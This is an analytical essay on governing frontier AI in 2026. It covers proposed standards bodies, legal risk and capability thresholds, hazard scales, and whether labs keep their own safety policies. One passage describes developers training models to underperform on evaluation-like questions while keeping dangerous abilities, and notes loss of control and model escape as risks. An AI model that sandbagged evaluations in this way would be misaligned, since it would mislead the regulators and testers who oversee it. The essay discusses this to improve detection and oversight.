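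By the end of November, some AI companies were asking for a legal mandate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours a federal agency with power to block unsafe models, wrote that only a mandate could ensure that every company complies, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. Still, a company can easily support a test before one of its models fails it. A company that stood to lose several months of revenue over a failure might well decide that the test wasn't robust, and it would be paying part of the testers' budget.

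### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examine this funding problem and four others. They think a FINRA-like body could be a reasonable solution, provided its founders settle these problems in its design. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

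Their objection about independence rests on a comparison with credit-rating agencies. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, so an agency known for harsh ratings risks losing customers to a more generous one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their best ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Evaluators paid by the AI companies they evaluate would face a similar conflict of interest.

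The comparison fits the September accord, under which each company picks its own auditor, better than it fits Hassabis's plan. His plan has only one standards body, so a laboratory can't take its model to a more lenient reviewer. But the laboratories could jointly threaten to cut the body's budget, and any of them could leave during the voluntary phase. FINRA guards against such pressure by giving public members a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this safeguard may weaken over time as the public members acquire conflicts of interest.

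FINRA has never had to deal with the problem of secrecy, because none of its inspections has produced information that was itself a national security asset. A test that shows how a model breaks into hardened networks would produce such information. The standards body would also hold unreleased models from every leading laboratory, which would make it an attractive target for spies. If intelligence agencies take too much control, the body could become one of their branches without the usual protections. If they are too little involved, the United States might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

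Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. They add that the public would distrust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Governments were already dividing into groups in November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call, a declaration backing common technical standards and some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

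Access and measurement are perhaps the most basic difficulties. Evaluators now get models at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement, so an independent body may be able to examine only what companies choose to show it. Few people can evaluate these models, and most of them already work for private companies. Even with full access, the results would be considerably uncertain, and a model's certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model.

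### Separating the rules, the tools and the tests

The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose is to divide the body's work among separate organizations with separate money:

- Neutral funders, with no money from AI companies, would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested".
- The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, through an engineering organization such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators get comparable results.
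- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the tests. Their example is a partnership between RAND, which has experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has expertise in civil rights.

This arrangement would make it harder for a company to influence both the standard and the result. It is less clear who would pay the evaluators, whose work is likely to be expensive. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to sign agreements that combine several years of funding with access to their models, including ones they use only internally, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. This would prevent a company from cutting the budget after a bad result, but some of the money would still come from industry.

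They also recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day. That is hard to combine with Hassabis's final step, in which each model must pass a test before deployment. A body could require both, but its founders would have to decide what happens when a company with good processes produces a model that fails.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

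Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, argues that Hassabis's plan would give AI companies too much influence over how the body operates, and that businesses that profit from a product should not decide how much risk society accepts from it. She wants governments to build a public oversight institution with its own expertise, so improving the body's design would not fully satisfy her.

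Supporters can reply that the body would have federal oversight and a mostly independent board, and that its work of measuring abilities is technical. But choosing a pass mark requires judging how much danger is acceptable. If a test finds that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 to 2 per cent, the measurement alone doesn't determine whether the model should be released. Ramos is right that a public authority should make this choice, even if a private body does the testing.

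The stronger reply is that a purely public tester would take time to build. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the federal centre for AI testing had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials also said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries people who want its findings to be independent of politics. The centre's weaknesses also support Ramos's call for public investment.

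Sacks raised a different objection in late November, when, according to Ya Libnan, he called Amodei's plan for mandatory audits "regulatory capture" because the fixed costs would burden smaller companies. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* observes that Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier avoids much of this problem. The exemption might not cover a small company that adapts a downloadable frontier model for its own use, since the adapted model may still reach the threshold.

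### From federal plan to private body

The US government considered a plan close to Hassabis's original one. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was weighing an independent regulator with industry input. Kahn writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, which would have put the SEC in charge of oversight.

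That effort stalled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body. CNN traced their discussions to Hassabis's July essay, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch a body without government oversight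 by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The planned body would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. In September, its working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would share that work with the federal centre. The group did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to join the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold. The body's enforcement powers remained undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

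The SEC can correct FINRA when it is too lenient. Without federal oversight, the body would lack this important part of the FINRA model. Ramos asks whether US antitrust law might obstruct an agreement among competitors to restrict production, and the lack of oversight may increase that risk. US courts have sometimes shielded securities rules from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. Three competitors that agreed privately to delay their models would have a weaker defence.

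As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the body, and Congress has not given it any powers. Tam wrote in *United States* in late November that bipartisan bills for independent audits and testing before deployment had yet to become law. If the body opened on the terms reported in September, a laboratory could release a model that failed the body's tests and face no legal penalty.

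## The case for public thresholds backed by law

Supporters of legal thresholds want a public authority to decide how dangerous a model may be, publish the answer, and stop companies that ignore it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The people who would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model are not the people who profit from releasing it.
2. One company's restraint prevents less harm if its rivals do not match it.
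3. Companies write their thresholds in such different terms that a weak one can pass for a strong one.

They conclude that every developer should have to meet a shared minimum threshold of the kind Anterola and colleagues propose, and that someone outside the company should judge whether a model has crossed it.

### The three premises

The made-up model from the first section added $1.3 billion of expected harm a year on public release, but only $130 million with vetted customers. Suppose public release also earns the developer an extra $300 million a year. If lawsuits and lost customers make the developer pay for a tenth of the harm, the extra $1.17 billion of harm costs it $117 million, so the developer still gains $183 million. Other people bear the remaining $1.05 billion. Public release could still be the right choice if customers gained enough from it, but the developer would choose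 it even if they didn't.

Liability in court would give a company reason to weigh harm properly without a threshold only if the company could pay for all of the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has little financial reason to care how much larger the damage gets.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks self-regulation is not enough to ensure that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen went further in a September letter to Senate leaders, posted online by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wrote that AI companies cannot be trusted to set the rules that protect public safety, and asked for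 binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

OpenAI accepts the second premise. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. If two companies have equally capable models and only one restricts access, criminals can use the other's, so the careful company gives up revenue and prevents very little.

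Companies do sometimes hold back unilaterally. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in late November that his company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Competition discourages restraint but doesn't rule it out. The same pressure exists between countries, which is a problem for supporters of a national law. Congress can bind anyone who sells a model in the United States, but it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that criminals anywhere can download.

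The third premise is the easiest to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the companies' frameworks. xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, while others sort models into risk levels or describe dangerous abilities in words. Nobody can tell whether a benchmark score is a stricter threshold than "meaningful help to a novice" without testing the same model against both.

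Even one company's wording can be hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues report that before Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons, it acknowledged that its Opus 4.7 model and "many models already" gave the significant help the threshold described, if the threshold was read very literally. Anthropic argued that the literal reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address. It may well have been right, but it was interpreting its own rule to judge its own model.

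These premises support a common floor more directly than they support a law, because the companies could agree on a floor among themselves and appoint a single judge for all of them. The case for a law depends mostly on the companies that would stay out of such an agreement. In September, the group planning a private standards body did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to join its first evaluations.

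### What supporters of voluntary review accept

Supporters of voluntary review accept much of this. In its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several of the largest developers, treats thresholds as a normal part of safety policy and acknowledges that they vary between companies. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to external auditors, which suggests they also accept that a company should not be the only judge of its own controls.

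OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether an outside judge should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the proposals they published eight days apart in June. OpenAI's plan does not let its evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's lets the government block or reverse one.

They also disagree about how much the public should know. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the company had submitted Astra for federal review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. The public therefore has to rely on Altman's account of how the review went.

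A government can publish a threshold while keeping its tests secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) points out that US export rules for encryption long set a public threshold in bits of key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without learning how officials broke codes. De Mooy likewise wants the government to publish a list of the AI abilities that trigger a review and keep the tests for them classified.

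### Risk thresholds as a basis for capability thresholds

A public authority would still have to decide what kind of threshold to publish. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly limit the risk of harm, which is what people care about. A risk threshold might limit, for example, how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. But risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability. The paper therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

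In the made-up example, criminals made 10,000 attempts a year before the model arrived, and 2 per cent succeeded, each success causing $1 million in harm. With the model, they make 30,000 attempts a year. If the limit on added harm is $1 billion a year, the success rate can rise to 4 per cent, because annual harm would then be 30,000 × 0.04 × $1 million, or $1.2 billion, which is $1 billion more than before. Experts would then estimate what performance on a cyber range corresponds to a 4 per cent success rate and set the capability threshold there. Later models would only have to be tested on the range.

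The same arithmetic shows why Koessler and colleagues don't want release decisions to rest on risk estimates alone. If the model led criminals to make 60,000 attempts instead of 30,000, the limit would allow a success rate of only 2 per cent, a rate they would reach even if the model did nothing to improve their chances. At 15,000 attempts, the limit would allow 8 per cent. Nobody can predict the number of attempts that precisely before release, and a company eager to launch could defend the estimate that suits it.

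A capability threshold derived in this way still contains those guesses, but experts can argue about them once, in advance, instead of before every launch. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, and they would give these thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable.

### What experts want from a threshold

Jonas Schuett, one of Koessler's co-authors, also led the main survey of expert opinion on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

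| Statement, paraphrased | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

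The surveyed experts clearly rejected letting companies set the thresholds, even temporarily. They also mildly opposed letting governments set them, and preferred that several groups do it together. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, so the survey gives little support for writing a single number into law.

People who worked in the private sector were less enthusiastic about outside oversight. They gave a score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. They were about neutral (−0.08) on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which others supported at 0.70. Only about 25 people in these comparisons worked in the private sector.

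The high scores for verifiability and enforceability may mean less than they seem to, because few people would say they want a threshold nobody can check. The survey also did not ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

### Amodei's aviation-style agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. He had earlier favoured laws that required companies only to disclose their safety procedures and tests. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have missed the real dangers. He thinks the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model removed that reason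 for waiting.

Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release, with protections against political favouritism.

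The compute threshold only determines which models need testing. In a public consultation alongside the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 26 of the 45 participants said that compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold.

Anthropic later turned the plan into a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill's power to block models is much narrower. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there is a foreseeable risk of the model soon killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the limits in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research, one of the four areas in Amodei's essay, is not a ground for blocking.

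This means the final decision would depend on a risk threshold, the kind of threshold that Koessler and colleagues consider hard to evaluate reliably. The government would have to face a well-funded company in court and defend estimates such as the number of future attacks. A bill that also named capabilities, such as completing a specified network attack unaided, would give the judge a more definite question. However, the court hearing does protect a developer from an official who simply dislikes the company.

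In late November, Amodei also proposed mandatory safety thresholds and risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a ban or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

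### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes sorting models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The federal standards institute (NIST), the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

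The plan borrows from two existing scales. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by how far the consequences of an accident could reach, from the immediate work area to people off the site. The category depends largely on how much of each radioactive material the facility holds, which inspectors can measure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels from 1 to 4 for laboratory work, based on factors such as how easily a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Biosafety levels depend more on expert judgement than the nuclear categories do, and an AI hazard scale would probably be more like them.

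Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check during development whether the safeguards fit each model's hazard level. This could catch a dangerous model that a company uses internally and never submits for release.

The framework's enforcement is less developed than its scale. It requires defence contractors to test their AI and disclose known risks, with civil penalties for those that knowingly conceal serious ones. It has no comparable penalties for companies that sell models to the public, and it does not specify whether examiners could stop a release. Amodei's plan, by contrast, is more definite about blocking releases than about where the threshold should be.

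### What nuclear and aviation regulators can measure

Aviation regulators can set numerical safety targets because engineers know how often parts fail. Under FAA guidance for large passenger aircraft, a failure that would destroy the plane should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new design for a billion hours to check, so engineers test the parts and combine the results. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the plane is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, it would be lost once in a billion hours. Nuclear regulators use similar methods to estimate how often a reactor core would suffer damage, and the US regulator has used a benchmark of once in 10,000 years of operation.

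An AI model has no parts with known failure rates to combine in this way. Nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, according to a report on AI in nuclear facilities quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology outlet. The report concerns AI that makes mistakes while helping to run a plant. Deliberate misuse is harder to measure because attackers search for inputs that defeat a safeguard, and the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what they will find.

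Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s and reports little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. That is a good reason not to call a model "safe" just because it passed a test. But the United States began certifying aircraft in 1926, long before engineers could calculate such failure rates. Aviation regulators still don't rely on failure rates for software. Instead, they require more rigorous development and testing where a fault would have worse consequences, much as the hazard scale would require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

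Regulators can also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this practice, already used in nuclear power and aviation, to AI. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator can reject it for a missing step without calculating the probability of a disaster.

Aviation also shows how a certification system can fail. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Boeing underestimated the danger of a flight-control system that could act on a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Amodei's plan would let private organisations do the testing, and its effectiveness would depend heavily on how closely the government inspected them.

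### Saturated tests and training for the test

A test saturates when most new models get nearly full marks, so it no longer distinguishes between them. If every frontier model completes the network attack unaided, the saturated test still shows that they have all crossed the floor and all need the safeguards. But officials may also need to know whether the newest model has reached a higher level, which requires having harder tests ready before the old ones saturate. A law can require an agency to keep developing harder tests.

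A developer may also optimize for the test. It benefits from a low score, so it could train a model to do badly on questions that resemble the test while leaving the dangerous ability mostly intact. Public benchmarks like those in xAI's framework make this easier. To detect such training, an agency can use tests the developer hasn't seen, examine a version of the model without safeguards, and briefly train a copy on the dangerous task to see whether a hidden ability appears.

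These precautions make the result harder for the public to check. An agency can keep its test secret to stop companies from training for it, but then outsiders have to trust the agency. A second team with security clearance could repeat the test, and the agency could publish old tests after replacing them. Some secrecy would remain, but far less than if the threshold were also classified.

### A wrong number in law

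A legislature may need years to correct a threshold it writes into a statute, so it makes more sense to let an agency set the number. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would have a regulator set standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

However, the blueprint forbids the regulator from lowering a standard once it is set. This protects standards from lobbying, but it would make an unnecessarily strict one hard to correct before the law expires. A better rule might let the regulator relax a standard after publishing its evidence and obtaining an independent review.

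A weak federal threshold does more damage if states cannot set stricter ones. The ARI blueprint lets states pass laws that go further than the federal minimum. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws, as would a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies would find one national rule simpler to follow, but if that rule also prevents stricter ones, it sets the maximum standard as well as the minimum.

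### Incumbents and small developers

Anthropic's bill is a large company's attempt to shape the rules. It would impose costs on Anthropic, but it would also bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model. The bill comes five months after an export-control order froze Anthropic's own model. Congress can use a company's technical knowledge without accepting its view of how much power the government should have. A published threshold helps because rivals and critics can see what the company asked for and what it got.

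Small developers could be exempt. Anthropic's framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. If compliance costs $5 million a year, as in the earlier made-up example, a company that just reaches the revenue limit would spend 1 per cent of its AI revenue on it, which seems affordable.

But an exemption based on size can let dangerous models through. A firm with 20 employees could stay well below all of these limits and still build a molecular design tool, which is an AI system that proposes chemicals, proteins or genetic sequences with chosen properties. A law could generally exempt small firms from audits and reports but still require a test for the few specialised tools that might cross a biological threshold. The government could pay for the test.

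## Whether companies keep the limits they set themselves

A law on dangerous models would add little if AI companies reliably kept the limits they set themselves. Several researchers have tried to find out whether they do, mostly by reading what the companies publish. In 2026, a few decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic also showed what a company may do when restraint is against its interests.

### Keeping, breaking and rewriting

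Suppose a company promises that, before release, outsiders will test any model that can complete a network attack unaided. If the company builds such a model, it keeps the commitment by having outsiders test it before release and breaks it by releasing the model without that test. If it changes "will" to "may" a week before the release, it has rewritten the commitment and can skip the test without breaking it. If none of its models can complete the attack, nobody learns whether the company would have kept the commitment.

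Outsiders can't easily judge a company's decision to rewrite its own rules. The company might change a rule because it has learned that the rule measures the wrong thing, or because the rule was about to delay a product, and the new wording could be the same in both cases. The change looks worse if it weakens the rule, if the company gives no reason, or if the old rule would soon have applied.

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), and the October 2024 entry includes small examples of the company breaking its own rules and rewriting them. Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It reported the lapse and extended the interval to six months, reasoning that rushing makes tests worse. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting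 it to reason step by step. That was probably the more serious lapse, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case. Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic looked for and published them, and a company that never checked its own compliance would appear to have a better record.

### The White House commitments of 2023

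In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on these promises.

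The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For each company and indicator, they searched what the company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point if the documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each of the 480 pairs separately. They agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

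The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of voluntary review, since the Forum includes several of the companies with the most capable models.

The results were worse on some of the promises that matter most for dangerous capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks the commitments listed, including biological, chemical and cyber threats. They were also the only companies that demonstrably shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal testing institute access to their models. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The paper gives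 the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results, and the individual company scores it reports fit the lower figure.

However, a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. A company with excellent security also has good reasons not to describe it in detail. Other scores may be too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

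The average is therefore better read as the share of promises that the public could confirm than as the share that companies kept. That is still a problem for voluntary review, which relies on customers, journalists and courts to notice when a company falls short. Companies may also disclose more when it helps them sell their models. Every company reported what its models can do, while eight showed no evidence that they had kept their promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. The study can't establish whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because the companies might have done the same things without them.

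### What the written policies require

The 2023 commitments had no thresholds at which a company must stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the companies' own safety frameworks often do. Of the 12 policies in its December 2025 edition, nine had conditions for halting deployment, but only six also had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting development.

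METR recorded whether a policy had such a provision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the risk-management organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much the same 12 companies' policies commit them to. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who oversees the process.

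| Company | Capability thresholds | Condition for halting deployment | Condition for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
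| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

The median score was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third, and they publish their reasons for every score.

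Few of the thresholds are numerical. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative thresholds on dangerous abilities. OpenAI has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is reached when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. None of the companies set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

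The conditions for halting are often weak as well. METR counts xAI among the companies with a condition for halting deployment, but xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in certain cases, a commitment that is almost impossible to break. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at its Critical level is firmer, though its policy doesn't say whether the company would withdraw a model it had already released.

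These scores apply only to documents. A company might follow stricter rules internally than it publishes, or publish strict rules and ignore them. Stelling and colleagues mention one fairly clear case of a company ignoring its published rules. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

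### Policies that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and some of their commitments became weaker. xAI's February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds that the company left out of the final version in August. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability. xAI broke no rule, because the thresholds were only in a draft. The company also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with a statement that it "may" do so.

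Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and version 3.0 merged them into one general definition. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that would oversee the framework, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". Either company may have had good reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards.

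Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many readers took this wording, from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 removed the wording, and Anthropic explained its changes at length. Some of the strictest safeguards, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

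Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on the day of the change. The company had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. It also thought that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards required at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that found the highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

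Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI examine the new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version of the policy had limited this exception to an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for failing to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

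They see three courses the company could have taken:

- It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which in Anthropic's view would have meant falling behind less careful companies.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk.
- It could drop the promise and say so openly, as it did.

They prefer the last of these, though their first reaction was rather negative. They note that Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards and promised to report publicly every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return.

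Anthropic rewrote its commitment and, as far as outsiders can tell, did not break it. But it made the change when it had begun to doubt that it could keep the promise, which is when a promise is most useful to others. Its explanation also supports the case for a law, because it implies that competition makes some safeguards impractical for one company to adopt alone. Williams and Freund argue that, by this logic, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic's draft bill later that year partly addressed this criticism.

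Anthropic also argues that a company that must pause once its model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. This is a problem for supporters of both self-regulation and legal thresholds. The incentive grows with the severity of the consequence, so a legal penalty would probably strengthen it further unless someone other than the company decided what the test results meant.

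Dropping the cyber category was a smaller change than it sounds, because the old policy had never set a threshold for it. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the change, but suggest Anthropic may have come to think that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's earlier record offers better evidence of self-restraint. In May 2025, the company adopted stricter safeguards for its most capable models, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being sure that the models had crossed its threshold for known biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its High level for biology. Neither company interpreted the uncertain results in its own favour. In May 2025, however, Anthropic also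 narrowed the stricter security standard it was about to apply, in what it called a minor revision. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and an amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after it removed cyber operations from its policy, Anthropic introduced a model called Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to be certain which model was better, but none of the earlier models that Anterola and colleagues list had ever completed the attack.

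OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability under its written rule. It added safeguards, started an access programme for trusted users and published its test results. Anterola and colleagues call this a functioning commitment because OpenAI had stated the condition in advance and acted when a model met it. They judge that Anthropic's Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic restricted that model's release, although its own policy had no cyber threshold and so did not require it to.

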